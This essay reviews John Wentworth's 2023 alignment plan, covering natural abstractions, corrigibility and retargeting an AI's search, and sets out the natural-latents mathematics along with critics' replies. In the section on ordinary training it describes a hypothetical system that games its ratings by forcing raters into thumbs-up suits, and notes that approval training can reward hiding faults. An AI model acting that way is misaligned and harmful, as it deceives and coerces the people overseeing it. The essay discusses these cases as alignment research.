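# John Wentworth's "The Plan – 2023 Version" and the turn to natural latents

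## What the 2023 plan proposed and what it changed

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users want it to pursue. A help-desk chatbot rewarded for every ticket it closes may learn to close tickets without solving anyone's problem, and such a mismatch matters more as systems become more capable. The mismatch is hard to spot because of how modern AI is built. Developers run training data through a neural network, a large set of simulated neurons, until it performs well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. According to *The Story So Far*, a newcomer's account of the field, nobody really knows how the result works. Interpretability is the attempt to find out by examining the network's internals instead of only testing its behaviour.

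John Wentworth is an independent alignment researcher who has published an account of his research plan near the end of each year since 2021. The third, *The Plan − 2023 Version*, appeared on 29 December 2023, when he was working with David Lorell. In it he argues that researchers need a theory of abstraction before they can solve alignment, and he names a new piece of mathematics, natural latents, as the year's most legible progress.

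Wentworth came to the subject through bacteria and stock markets. In a 2022 interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he described how the bacterium *E. coli* finds sugar. It keeps swimming while the sugar concentration rises, and when the concentration falls, it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Biologists say the cell gathers information and makes decisions, yet their equations for it contain no goals or model of the world. Markets posed the opposite problem. Standard theorems imply that a trader who can't be exploited for free money must be maximizing a single measure of value, but financial markets are very hard to exploit and still have no such measure. Two markets can each go from holding 100 shares of Apple and 100 of Google to 150 of each, and then trade the shares at different rates because different traders grew rich along the way.

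Wentworth has cases like these in mind when he writes of confusion about agency, his term for a cluster of ideas that includes goals, world models and optimization. In *The Plan* (2021), the first of the yearly posts, he attributed the confusion to missing frames, meaning that researchers do not know which questions matter, which approximations hold, or how to split the problem into parts. People who launch satellites know these things about their own field and can expect them to hold for the next mission.

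### The steps of the 2023 plan

The plan's first step is to clear up enough confusion about agency and abstraction to build interpretability tools that work and generalize to systems and situations their inventors never tried. Researchers then use those tools to look through an AI's internal concepts for a good alignment target, and "retarget the search" so that the AI pursues it. Wentworth leaves the rest as an ellipsis and the word "Profit!", and calls the whole sequence a "median happy trajectory", a middling version of how things might go well.

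All of this depends on the idea of a natural abstraction, a high-level concept that many different minds in the same environment would come to use. Temperature is the usual example. A cook needs to know how hot the oven is, not the speed of each air molecule inside it. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that a wide variety of minds, trained or evolved in one environment, generally converge on roughly the same concepts. The alternative is that an AI has an alien ontology, where an ontology is the set of concepts and variables into which a mind divides the world. People already divide food in different ways, as when shops sort it by aisle and nutritionists by nutrient. If an AI's concepts divide the world differently from ours, a search through them for something like "what the user wants" could fail.

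Wentworth had set out the last step in a 2022 post, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. An engineer identifies the AI's own representation of the target, finds the part of the AI that searches for plans, and rewires that part to aim at the representation. This is similar to entering a new address into a satnav without changing how it finds routes. The method sets the goal directly instead of relying on training to instill it, but choosing the right goal remains as hard as before. Wentworth conceded that the bare scheme was not robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal. He also expected that engineers would have to compose the target in the AI's concept-language, since they would probably not find it ready-made, and that they would have to repeat the operation during training.

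The scheme also assumes that there is a general-purpose search to retarget, which several commenters doubted. One pointed to the chess engine Stockfish, which combines search with a great deal of specialized knowledge about winning. If it were asked to maximize the number of pawns it ever holds, its evaluation rules and endgame tables would become useless. Wentworth answered such objections by arguing that a capable system can generate its shortcuts on demand. For example, someone solving a maze can ignore the walls and use straight-line distance as a guide, which works for any pair of points in the maze. This reply is convincing when shortcuts depend on the environment, but much less so when they depend on the goal, as in chess. By 2023 Wentworth had hedged, saying that if general-purpose search turned out not to be common in trained systems, the theory would still have delivered powerful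 interpretability.

Wentworth can hedge in this way because his work does not depend on any one route. He looks for what he calls robust bottlenecks, subproblems that block many different routes to a goal. His example is an engineer trying to build a solid-state amplifier in 1940, who would have benefited from learning to make prototypes quickly and finding ways to visualize electric fields, whichever material was eventually used. Wentworth thinks abstraction is such a bottleneck in alignment. If so, the plan's final target can change while the daily work stays the same, as happened between 2021 and 2023.

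### From human values to an open question

In 2021 the second step of the plan was ambitious value learning: build an AI that learns human values correctly and optimizes for them. Wentworth chose it because it offered the best outcome. He knew of one other strategy that might be easier and had no flaw likely to be fatal, which was to simulate people working on alignment for a very long time. He left that to others, mainly because he doubted that machine learning would imitate people accurately enough before it was too late. He gave his own plan a better than even chance of working in time, although his median guess was that artificial general intelligence would arrive in only 10 to 15 years.

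A year later, in *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022), he kept value learning as the long-term target but no longer as the first one. He argued that researchers should find out which of several possible targets an AI's internal concepts can naturally express, including human values, human mimicry, "Do What I Mean" and corrigibility, an AI's disposition to accept correction and shutdown by its overseers. The everyday picture of corrigibility is a working off switch. In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) says this requires an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

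The 2023 plan reconsidered corrigibility. Wentworth had mostly ignored it because the lists of desired properties looked to him like a grab-bag of tricks, and because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early centre of alignment theory, had found it incompatible with maximizing expected utility. He changed his mind after a conversation with MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky, from which he concluded that people value corrigibility, or parts of it, so anyone who wants to express human values mathematically has to solve the same mathematical problems anyway. He then reread MIRI's old results and found them weaker than he remembered. He also found an argument by Yudkowsky that corrigibility might have a simple core. In Yudkowsky's thought experiment, an AI builds another AI, knows that it is prone to errors in doing so, and asks how it would want its creation to behave. Wentworth did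 not adopt corrigibility as his target, but he came to think that the concept might be a real one and that experiments on actual networks would have to help settle which target to use.

The 2023 version leaves the choice of alignment target open, referring to "a good alignment target" where the 2021 plan had human values. It also drops ambitious value learning from the steps and omits the overall odds of success that Wentworth gave in 2021.

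### Progress against the earlier forecasts

In 2021 Wentworth hoped for a "thermometer of abstraction", a device that could take a simulated environment or a trained network and output its natural abstractions in a standard form. He expected to have efficient algorithms ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022, after which engineers would apply them to interpretability while he moved on.

The work did not produce the algorithms. Wentworth and Jeffery Andrade each tried to compute natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, but by Wentworth's account the attempts basically did not work. He reported that a test of "local" abstractions in an image-generating network had gone quite well, though he had not written it up. In a comment under *The Plan − 2024 Update* (2024), he explained that the network was small and trained on MNIST, a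 standard collection of handwritten digits, and that success had only required changing something in the image in any natural way.

Some of the shortfall came from a lack of time. Wentworth had accepted nearly every invitation to conferences and workshops in the first half of 2022, which he later considered a mistake, and had spent much of the rest training new researchers and writing introductory arguments. But theory was also progressing faster than he had expected, and application somewhat slower. He called this a potential red flag for theory losing touch with reality, but judged the discrepancy too small to worry about yet.

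In this 2022 post, Wentworth disclosed that he had privately estimated the original plan would take about 8 years, with 3 for the core concepts and 5 for the theory-practice gap, the work between a correct theory and a useful result in a real system. He expected the two kinds of work to overlap, and thought he was on schedule or slightly ahead. Counted from late 2021, the estimate would put the core concepts in place around the end of 2024 and the whole plan around the end of 2029. Wentworth does not revisit the figures in the 2023 post. By then, two years in, he had a better mathematical definition of a natural abstraction but had not yet proved the main theorem he hoped to build on it.

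The definition of natural latents repaired specific faults in Wentworth's earlier work. At the end of 2022 his best result was a proof about natural abstractions in Bayes nets, which are diagrams of variables linked by their direct influences on one another, and he planned next to implement the algorithms it implied. A year later he reported that natural latents work in finite systems, tolerate approximation, and apply to any probabilistic model, with or without a diagram. He and Lorell spent most of their time talking through how the mathematics would apply to test cases. Some of these involved a simulated rigid object, which a programmer can represent as connected particles, as cells that light up wherever the object is, or as a mesh that the program keeps redrawing. A theory of natural abstraction should find the same object in all three representations. When an idea looked workable, they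 coded it up in a toy system, which took days. For the last couple of months of 2023 they had also been trying the theory on a full-sized image generator.

Wentworth's second forecast was about the rest of the alignment field. In December 2022 he gave a 40% chance that it would converge, within one to two years, on decoding the internal language of neural networks as its main work. He had seen Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant, two other alignment theorists, arrive at roughly his own problem by early 2022, and he thought that interpretability researchers were approaching it from the experimental side. The forecast mattered because his better-than-even odds of 2021 had assumed that the field would settle on shared questions and tools within about five years, and that progress would then speed up. The 2023 post came out after the first year of the forecast window and doesn't mention the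 40%, though a reader asked in the comments how the convergence was going. In the post, Wentworth complains that interpretability researchers were still guessing at the units in which networks store concepts, which suggests that, by his own standard, it was not going especially well.

### Whether the agenda narrowed

The 2023 post continues Wentworth's existing focus on abstraction, though it can read as a retreat to a single topic. In 2021 he called abstraction "the main foundational piece" and had already spent a couple of years on it. In 2022, asked how the broader choice of targets had changed his day-to-day research, he answered that it had not. In the 2023 post, he names one tool as the year's progress, puts off several problems until after a theorem that does not exist yet, and can think of only two pieces of work that others could usefully do in parallel. His plans for other work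 did change, as he gave some of it up, passed some to other people, and delayed some.

Wentworth gave up little of his earlier plan. He no longer treated ambitious value learning as the fixed goal. The clearest other example is the set of algorithms he intended, at the end of 2022, to implement next, which he doesn't mention after he turns to natural latents.

He left a good deal more to others, most notably the work on selection theorems. These are hoped-for results on which internal structures training or evolution tends to produce, much as similar pressures gave sharks and dolphins similar body shapes. In 2021 they were the next big piece of his own roadmap, and he expected to "ride that train most of the way to the destination". He wanted to begin with modularity, the tendency of evolved and trained systems to consist of fairly separate parts. By 2023 he thought that singular learning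 theory had the right conceptual picture for this half of the plan and that the people developing it were headed in the right direction. The theory relates what a network learns to the geometry of its loss surface, a landscape in which each point is a possible setting of the network and the height is its error. Roughly, learning favours broad valleys over narrow ones. But he said he had not used the theory's central measure of complexity enough to judge it. The main thing he knew about the measure was that it generalizes the Bayesian information criterion, an older formula that he considered a poor approximation.

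Wentworth split corrigibility into two problems. He postponed the full problem, for an AI that is itself part of the world it acts on, until after the theorem, since it probably requires an understanding of abstraction. He thought others could start immediately on the narrower puzzle of finding a goal structure that escapes MIRI's negative results, and he mentioned productive exchanges with two people he names only as Elliot and Sami, the first of them probably Thornley. Little more than three weeks later, on 21 January 2024, Wentworth and Lorell published *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, their own attempt at part of the puzzle, which uses an agent made of subagents that can veto one another's plans. In the comments, Wentworth credited Thornley's work with getting him to think about subagents. In the plan, he also hoped that category theorists would extend the theory to abstraction without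 uncertainty, as in pure mathematics.

Postponing the thermodynamic arguments about agents was a real delay, because Wentworth had been trying in 2022 to unify them with natural abstraction. His working hypothesis then was that grokking, the sudden jump in which a network goes from memorizing its examples to handling new ones, is literally a phase change, like water freezing. In 2023 these arguments were the least legible of the postponed projects. Tiling agents, meaning agents that make copies of themselves, had never been his next project. They came up in 2021 mostly in a criticism of MIRI, which studied them through proofs about successor programs. Wentworth saw them instead as a baseline model of evolution, which starts with perfect copying and then adds mutations. He coined the phrase "reductive semantics" for the 2023 post, to name a theory of how words get their meaning from clusters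 in data about the physical world. Work on that theory had not begun when he postponed it.

So Wentworth narrowed the part of the agenda he meant to do himself. The plan needs an account of what forms inside trained systems as much as it did in 2021, but it now depends on other people to supply one. He kept the work on the structure of the environment, where he had replaced a definition that needed infinite systems and diagrams with one that did not.

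## Why Wentworth puts abstraction first, and how critics answer

Wentworth kept the work on abstraction for himself because he considers it a robust bottleneck. Nobody knows which route AI development will take, so researchers can't work backwards from it. But a subproblem that blocks several very different routes probably also blocks some that nobody has thought of, and AI development may well take one of those. In *The Plan – 2023 Version* he considers three approaches with little in common: interpretability, the theory of agents embedded in their world, and the improvement of philosophy itself. He argues that all three get stuck on the question of which structures in the world many kinds of mind turn into concepts, and what those concepts look like inside the mind.

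Wentworth's inference depends on how fairly he sampled the routes to alignment. He left out ordinary training, trial and error, and handing the research to AI because he considered them unworkable. Someone who thinks ordinary training might succeed will see a bottleneck on a smaller share of the routes than he does.

### Picking a unit or discovering it

His most concrete case starts from ROME, a 2022 technique for editing facts in a language model. It can make a model complete sentences as though the Eiffel Tower were in Rome. A network's weights form large grids of numbers, and ROME adds a "low-rank" adjustment to one of them. The simplest such adjustment is a grid made by multiplying one column of numbers by one row, which makes one pattern in the input trigger one pattern in the output. Someone retargeting an AI's search this way would look for a low-rank piece that seems to represent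 the desired goal and edit it.

Wentworth expects such edits to be fragile because the pieces are polysemantic, meaning that each helps to represent several unrelated things. He attributes this to the choice of unit. A researcher decides that concepts are represented by neurons, low-rank pieces or directions in the space of activations (the numbers passing through the network), mainly because these are easy to measure. The concepts then appear spread across many units, as a city's neighbourhoods would on a map divided by postcode.

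He calls the general lesson "We Don't Get To Choose The Ontology" and illustrates it with an office. A manager assigns one team to pile up rocks and another to test widgets, and tells them to consult each other only about floor space. The widget team plans to have all the rocks removed and to install a resonator that will shake the whole building. Neither plan affects floor space, so the manager approves both. Someone had to study the work first to find out which parts could be handled separately. Wentworth thinks early AI researchers made the same mistake as the manager when they coded their own divisions of the world by hand. Brute-force training later found better divisions, but people couldn't see them.

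A researcher who finds the right unit must still say what it represents in a form that people will read correctly. Wentworth would like that form to be mathematical, because robust engineering depends on mathematical descriptions. One commenter could not picture where anyone would begin to write "helpfulness" in Python, and preferred to compare networks directly with recordings of brain activity. The post has no worked example for such a concept and no measurements of how often ROME-style edits fail.

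Another commenter, Chris Leong, asked whether dictionary learning had already found the right units. Networks can store more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept its own overlapping pattern of activity. In dictionary learning, a researcher separates these patterns by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the activity from a few entries in a large dictionary. Wentworth, who had not studied the method closely, replied that it might be basically right, since it built on toy experiments that had already done some of the discovery. But he would count arbitrary-looking design choices as "a very bad sign", and he wanted to know what the entries represented in the data.

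Later results bore out much of his suspicion. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries of about 131,000 entries on the same part of the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting point. The dictionaries shared just 30% of their entries. In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Simple detectors trained on the network's raw activity worked better on unfamiliar prompts than detectors built on dictionary entries, and the team shifted its effort elsewhere.

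Size was a smaller obstacle than one of Wentworth's commenters had feared, since Anthropic had trained a dictionary with 34 million entries on a commercial model in 2024. The remaining doubts were about the unit itself. In January 2025 the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq co-wrote a post called "Activation space interpretability may be doomed", and later that month he co-wrote another on a method that divides up a network's weights instead. Dictionaries are still useful for exploring what a network might contain, but a list of concepts that changes with the random seed is not the ontology Wentworth is looking for. The results are evidence against this choice of unit, but they don't settle whether a natural unit exists.

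### The same gap in agency and philosophy

An embedded agent, such as a bacterium, is part of the world it acts on. Wentworth wants a mathematical test that could detect whether anything in a physics simulation is copying itself. No copy matches the original atom for atom, so he thinks defining what counts as a copy is about 80% of the problem.

Preferences raise a similar difficulty. Someone who plants a tree wants the tree to be healthy, not just to believe that it is. But "the tree" is a latent variable, a quantity that the person doesn't observe directly but that their mental model uses to explain what they see. Nobody has a general method for matching such a variable to the real object it represents.

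Wentworth once tried a crude version of the search for an embedded mind. He took equations that biologists had fitted to the food-seeking of *E. coli* and looked for a simple probabilistic model inside them. A match was easy to find, but it was extremely unstable because his definition left too much unspecified. He concluded that the definition lacked a constraint, and suggested that an agent's variables should correspond to things in its surroundings. The test shows that his definition was too loose, but not that this is the constraint it needed.

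Some people, including Wei Dai, think alignment can't be solved without progress on metaphilosophy, the question of how to do philosophy better. They worry that people are bad at working out what they want and will train AI systems on their mistakes. Wentworth estimates that 60 to 80% of philosophy consists of finding precise formulations of intuitive concepts, work that a theory of abstraction could help with.

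An example from the comments suggests that the remainder may be the more dangerous part. A community trains an AI to respect its ancestors, which to the community includes telling their history and praying to them. The AI learns that there are no spirits, so it keeps telling the history but drops the prayers. But the people wanted the rituals for their own sake. Wentworth called this an excellent example of the problem, yet even with a perfect definition of "ancestor", the community would not have learned that it cared about the rituals.

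### Whether the world is too messy

Many people expect any tidy set of concepts to break down because the world has fresh complications at every scale. Wentworth used to agree. He now argues that an approximation does little harm as long as it holds everywhere. Let U(x) be the true value of option x and V(x) an approximate score that is never off by more than ε. Let a be the option with the highest score and b the one that is really best. Then:

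V(a) ≥ V(b) ≥ U(b) − ε

U(a) ≥ V(a) − ε ≥ U(b) − 2ε

So the option with the highest score is at most 2ε worse than the best option. If a restaurant guide is never wrong by more than half a star, its top pick is at most one star worse than the best restaurant in town. The Soviet nail factory in the familiar story failed differently. Planners counted nails, so the factory made huge numbers of useless thumbtacks. The count had been a fair guide to value only among ordinary nails.

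The proof is sound, but it assumes that such a score exists for the concepts that matter, which is the hard part. Wentworth's evidence that some concepts can be pinned down this firmly is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Suppose a secure device leaks a radio signal, and its designers make sure that the leak has zero correlation with the secret inside. The leak can still give away information. If the secret is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the leak is its square, the correlation is zero, yet anyone who picks up the leak knows whether the secret was 0. If the mutual information is zero, however, the leak and the secret are statistically independent, so an adversary can learn nothing about the secret from the signal, however hard they search.

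He also appeals to chaos. Each collision between gas molecules magnifies even slight uncertainty about their motion, so an observer soon knows nothing useful about the gas except a few conserved quantities, such as its total energy. This is as true of a superintelligence as of a person, so both have a reason to use the same concepts.

Biology and neural networks are harder cases, because nobody can derive their concepts from a conservation law. Uri Alon's textbook on biological circuits persuaded Wentworth by showing that gene regulatory networks look nothing like random graphs. He also says that people who expected neural networks to be inscrutable were surprised when Chris Olah found readable structure in them.

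But people may notice the readable parts and skip the rest. In a comment on the 2025 plan, one reader pointed out that nobody can explain intuitively why methanol freezes at −98°C rather than −96°C. A simulation gives the right number, but a diagram of the causes would have arrows going everywhere, so textbooks leave the explanation out. Another commenter observed that fish fins and dolphin flippers do the same job with different parts. Fish move their fins with muscles inside the body, while a flipper contains finger bones and muscles. A researcher who knew what a part was for could still be wrong about how it divides into smaller parts.

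### Two prongs and a theorem

Wentworth calls the two halves of his plan "prongs". *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) labels the study of environments, which includes natural latents, "territory-first" and the study of trained systems "mind-first". It describes the mind-first prong as much less developed. A researcher working on that prong would train several kinds of network on images or video of the physical world and look for regularities in what the networks store and how they store it.

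He hopes the prongs will together lead to a "grand theorem" that certain structures in any system under selection pressure tend to correspond to natural abstractions in its environment. Interpretability researchers could use such a theorem to work out which units to look for and what they stand for. The same structures should exist in the human brain, so the theorem would also justify translating between a network's concepts and a person's. Finally, it would make possible a "pragmascope", Wentworth's term for a tool much like the thermometer of abstraction he had hoped for in 2021. Its user would train a network on the environment, pick out the structures the theorem identifies, and translate them into a form people can read.

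One difficulty is that singular learning theory, which Wentworth favours for studying networks, in its basic form describes an ideal learner that weighs every possible setting of the network at once, while real training moves by small local steps. One commenter gave a rough calculation for a solution with 1,000 parts. If the parts are useless until all are in place, training needs on the order of e^(1000c) steps, for some constant c, so it will never find the solution. If it can learn the parts in useful chunks of at most 50, it needs about e^(50c) steps. Two networks in the same environment might therefore acquire different concepts because different chunks could be learned during their training. The commenter had not worked the argument out rigorously.

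Wentworth warns that theorists can choose an ontology too, usually by adopting an ad hoc mathematical definition. A commenter on *Natural Latents*, a later post on the theory's concepts, raised a version of this worry. Dogs form a cluster if you compare genomes and fur, but anyone who thinks to compare those already knows what dogs are like. The commenter granted that the clusters stay stable under different choices of relevant properties, which is interesting in itself but doesn't explain where the list of properties came from.

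### Whether different networks converge

The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that separately trained networks will come to share concepts. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks by checking whether they placed the same images close together. The more capable networks were more similar by this measure. Language models also became more similar to vision models as they improved, but the highest similarity score was only about 0.16 out of 1, and the paper left open whether that was a lot or a little.

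Rishi Jha and colleagues (2025) provided stronger evidence in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. They took pairs of models that turn a text into a long list of numbers, and trained a translator to convert one model's lists into the other's without showing it the same text in both. The translated lists had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the true ones, where 1 means pointing in the same direction. In the best cases, the method matched more than 8,000 shuffled texts perfectly. This is hard to explain unless the models arrange meanings in much the same way. Still, the models had all learned from human writing, so the shared pattern could come from how people write as well as from how the world divides.

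The clearest evidence on the other side comes from networks that each draw a single picture. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Akarsh Kumar and colleagues took networks that people had evolved by repeatedly picking images they liked, and used standard training to make other networks draw the same images. The outputs were nearly identical, but in the evolved network that drew a skull, changing a single weight could open the mouth or close an eye, while similar changes to the trained one mostly distorted the picture. So nearly identical behaviour does not guarantee similar internals. These networks were tiny, though, and each learned only one image, so training did little to favour concepts that work elsewhere.

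Other critics doubt the prediction itself. In *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, Soto (2024) argued to Wentworth that pressure, volume and temperature summarize a gas well only for observers whose senses track large-scale quantities. Wentworth replied that without extremely precise early measurements, nobody can predict much else about the gas. That reply works for a gas, where chaos destroys the predictive value of other summaries, but most of what people care about is less thoroughly mixed. *Abstractions are not Natural* makes a similar argument. *Deconfusing Ontology in AI Alignment* goes further, objecting that researchers try to identify networks' ontologies without a compelling case that networks form them at all.

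### Concepts that depend on the speaker

Even if networks converge on trees and temperatures, they may not converge on what people value. A commenter on the 2023 plan gave the example of "contamination". Nobody says that a pinch of salt contaminated the chips if it made them delicious, because the word implies a bad result, and what counts as bad depends on a lifetime of learning in the speaker's brain. "Flourishing" has the same problem, since it partly means whatever the speaker would approve of. A commenter on the 2025 plan added "love" and "humor", which may be natural concepts for a human brain but not for an AI.

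Wentworth replied that a theory of meaning could handle "contamination" by pointing to the speaker, as it does for the word "I". The word means roughly that something has gone badly for the speaker's goals, and one can say that without knowing what the goals are. The objector accepted this, but noted that an AI told to maximize flourishing would need a detailed account of those goals. Wentworth had already said that nobody should aim an AI at a first-pass definition of "human flourishing". The two ended up with similar views, but the objection still applies where it matters most for the plan, because a pointer is enough to understand a sentence about human values, while an AI must be able to work out what those values are before it can act on them.

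### Retargeting values spread through a mind

The last step of the plan assumes that an engineer can change an AI's goal without rebuilding the AI. A commenter on the 2025 plan argued that people's values are spread across habits, drives, principles and relationships rather than held in one replaceable part, and expected the first artificial general intelligence to be similar. Giving such a mind a precise new goal might then be about as hard as writing a mind from scratch.

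Another commenter answered that people retarget themselves all the time. They can imagine having quite different goals and make plans that are not much worse than their real ones. They also solve hard problems by breaking them into subproblems and working on each in turn, so their general problem-solving machinery must accept new targets easily. An engineer who could access that machinery might be able to keep it aimed at one target.

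The objector accepted this for periods of about ten minutes, but then considered fifty years. In the objector's example, a clever person lives alone for that long on an island with plenty of food, and an engineer may make one small edit to get them to spend much of the time on a chosen problem in number theory. Sooner or later the person will ask why they are doing this. An edit that stopped them asking would also damage their ability to decide which questions are worth pursuing, which they need to solve the problem. False memories of a promised reward might work, but the engineer could usually just offer a real one. Nudging the person's interests might also work, if they already half cared about the problem.

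After some hours of thought, the objector became somewhat more optimistic about well-defined research problems, at perhaps a tenth of full effort, and thought repeated edits more promising than a single one. That is a real concession, but the plan has to install human values, a stranger target than a theorem, in a system that may keep changing itself indefinitely. The subproblem argument makes short-term retargeting plausible but offers little evidence about whether the new goal would last.

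### Why not ordinary training

Wentworth gives roughly a 10% chance to "alignment by default", in which networks learn human-like concepts on their own and developers then use ratings and repeated fixes to steer them towards the right ones. He expects networks to learn such concepts, but human raters make systematic errors, so the concept that best predicts their ratings is "what raters will approve" rather than "what is good".

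He illustrates the difference with a system trained partly in simulation. In the simulation, it can force simulated people into suits that can only give a thumbs-up. The real raters outside would mark this down, so it learns not to. Once it acts in the real world, the same goal of high ratings favours putting the real raters into the suits. This requires the system to have an accurate model of where the ratings come from, but not to scheme over the long term.

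Commenters discussed an OpenAI approach that might weaken this argument. Developers would collect a modest set of labels, perhaps 10,000, check them carefully, and train a model on them to judge everything else. One participant said the real difficulty was getting that model to generalize properly, which more careful labelling would not solve. Developers would therefore still face much the same question Wentworth starts from, which is what concept the network has learned from the labels. But his 10% is a judgement rather than a calculated figure, and someone who thinks researchers can study generalization directly has reason to choose a higher one.

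Wentworth objects to relying on trial and error because it only fixes problems people notice. If developers miss a problem ten times, they will probably miss it the eleventh, and training on human approval rewards a system for hiding its faults. He compares the task to building a mile-high tower in 1600, when the quickest route would have been to study materials and structures rather than put up a series of slightly taller buildings. A commenter replied that sensible builders would also try a few smaller towers first. Another disputed Wentworth's claim that developers would do better to iterate on a raw predictive model, arguing that models tuned on human feedback follow instructions much better. Wentworth is right that any catastrophe would involve a problem that trial and error failed to fix, but this is close to true by definition and doesn't show how likely such a failure is.

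### Observations that would decide the disputes

Researchers could test claims about units of representation by decomposing the same network several times with different random seeds and dictionary sizes. It would support Wentworth's view if some method kept producing the same parts, and if edits to those parts also worked on unfamiliar inputs. If every method kept producing different parts, that would favor the critics who doubt that networks have an ontology. To test convergence, researchers would have to use the theory to identify the variables in an environment before examining any network, then find those variables in networks with different designs, sensors and goals. Similarity scores alone can't establish convergence, because shared training data can also make networks similar.

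A test for value-laden words would compare a network's use of "flourishing" with people's considered judgements in situations new to both. Persistent disagreement, alongside good agreement on words like "tree", would support the objection. A test of retargeting would make a small edit to a long-running agent's goal, then give the agent enough time and freedom to question what it is doing. The telling evidence on ordinary training would come from faults that developers plant in a system. If routine testing and feedback reliably exposed these faults, 10% would look too low, but Wentworth's pessimism would be justified if training taught the system to hide them.

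## Natural latents: definition, theorems and limits

Wentworth's earlier mathematics started from the game of telephone, in which players whisper a message down a line and pass on any mishearings. His Telephone Theorem of 2021 shows that, in a very long line, information about the original message can only shrink at each step, so it eventually levels off, and each later player passes on what remains almost perfectly. Wentworth treated this surviving information as a model of abstraction. A second result, the generalized Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, concerned the form of that information. If a short summary captures everything the data show about some underlying quantity, the data follow a maximum-entropy distribution, which adds as little as possible to what the summary specifies. The bell curve, for example, is the maximum-entropy distribution for a given average and spread.

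Two critical reviews appeared in March 2023. In one, *Natural Abstractions*, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner wrote out formal proofs of both theorems, which Wentworth had only sketched. They also objected that the theorems described infinite limits, that the definitions depended on the choice of variables, and that the theory did not cover how a mind encodes its abstractions.

Nate Soares, who had pursued the same idea at MIRI, was blunter. He wanted to know what the theory implied about windows, whose typical height and tint one could guess from other windows. The version he examined required infinitely many variables, and he found a case where the infinite result differed from the limit of the finite results. "There are only finitely many windows!" he objected. He also pointed out that the maximum-entropy theorem assumes a short summary exists, when he wanted to know why such summaries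 exist. Wentworth accepted both criticisms.

Wentworth claimed three improvements that December. Two of them, working with finite systems and tolerating approximation, answer the complaint about infinite limits. The third, doing without a diagram, only partly answers the complaint about variables, because someone still has to divide the system into parts. Soares's question about why short summaries exist remained open, as did the question of encoding.

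### Mediation and redundancy

The observed parts are X₁ to Xₙ, and the latent variable is Λ. The definitions use two measures from information theory. The entropy H(Y) is the average uncertainty about Y in bits. For example, a fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from P to Q is the average number of extra bits needed to describe data from P with a code designed for Q rather than P.

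Mediation means that the parts are independent of one another given Λ:

P[X, Λ] = P[Λ] ∏ⱼ P[Xⱼ | Λ]

The KL divergence from the left side to the right measures the error. In a simple case, early rolls of a loaded die help to predict later ones, but only by revealing the die's bias, so someone who already knows the bias learns nothing more from them.

Redundancy means that different parts carry the same information about Λ. In the form Wentworth and Lorell published in December 2023, no single part adds information about Λ once one has all the others. The bias of a die rolled 1,000 times roughly meets this condition, since leaving out one roll hardly changes the estimate. In July 2024, in *Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents*, they introduced a stricter version, and their September 2025 paper *Natural Latents* builds on it:

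H(Λ | Xⱼ) ≤ ε for every j

Now each part must be enough to recover Λ almost completely. A single roll provides little information about the bias, so the parts have to be larger, such as two batches of 500 rolls.

The older condition also allows a latent to include irrelevant information. Wentworth's example is a latent that combines a coin's bias with the rainfall in Honolulu on 7 April 2033. It meets the older condition because no flip adds information about the rainfall, but it fails the stricter one because the rainfall can't be worked out from the flips. Latents that meet the older condition are called stochastic, and those that meet the stricter one are called deterministic.

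### Why a mediator determines what both parts reveal

In the exact case with two parts, the central theorem is that if Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and another quantity, Λ′, can be computed from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone, then Λ determines Λ′.

To see why, fix a value of Λ. The two parts are now independent, so the copy of Λ′ computed from X₁ is independent of the copy computed from X₂, but the two copies are always equal. Suppose each copy takes a certain value with probability p. The probability that both take it is p because they are equal, and p² because they are independent. So p = p², which means p is 0 or 1. Once Λ is fixed, Λ′ therefore has only one possible value.

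When the conditions hold approximately, the uncertainty left in Λ′ is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error:

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

A natural latent satisfies both conditions, so the theorem applies to it in two ways. Any other mediator determines it, so it is the smallest mediator. It also determines everything else that can be recovered from each part, so it is the largest redundant quantity. Two natural latents over the same parts therefore determine each other and carry the same information. *A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* describes a natural latent as capturing "all and only" the shared information.

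Two well-separated chunks of gas in a sealed box illustrate this. A precise enough instrument can measure pressure and temperature from either chunk, and given those two numbers, the molecules in one chunk provide almost no further information about the molecules in the other. Pressure and temperature together are therefore approximately a natural latent. Whether the gas is hotter than 50°C is also recoverable from either chunk, and it follows from the temperature, as maximality requires. A complete record of the gas between the chunks would be another, far more detailed mediator, and anyone who had it could work out the pressure and temperature, as minimality requires.

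One reader noted that if the box started out warm on one side and cold on the other, the laws of motion leave faint correlations between distant molecules, which an unlimited computer could find. The chunks are therefore independent only for observers who can't track that much detail, a group that probably includes any physically realistic AI.

### Translation between two agents

The 2025 paper applies the theorem to two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses. If her latent is natural, this follows directly from minimality.

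Conversely, only a natural latent provides the guarantee. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, because once he knows X₁, X₂ adds no information about it. For Alice's latent to be a function of his, it must be computable from X₁ alone. Bob could also use X₂, so Alice's latent must be computable from X₂ alone as well. Her latent therefore satisfies redundancy, and the setup already assumes mediation. Without that assumption, Alice could use a constant, which translates into every ontology but carries no information.

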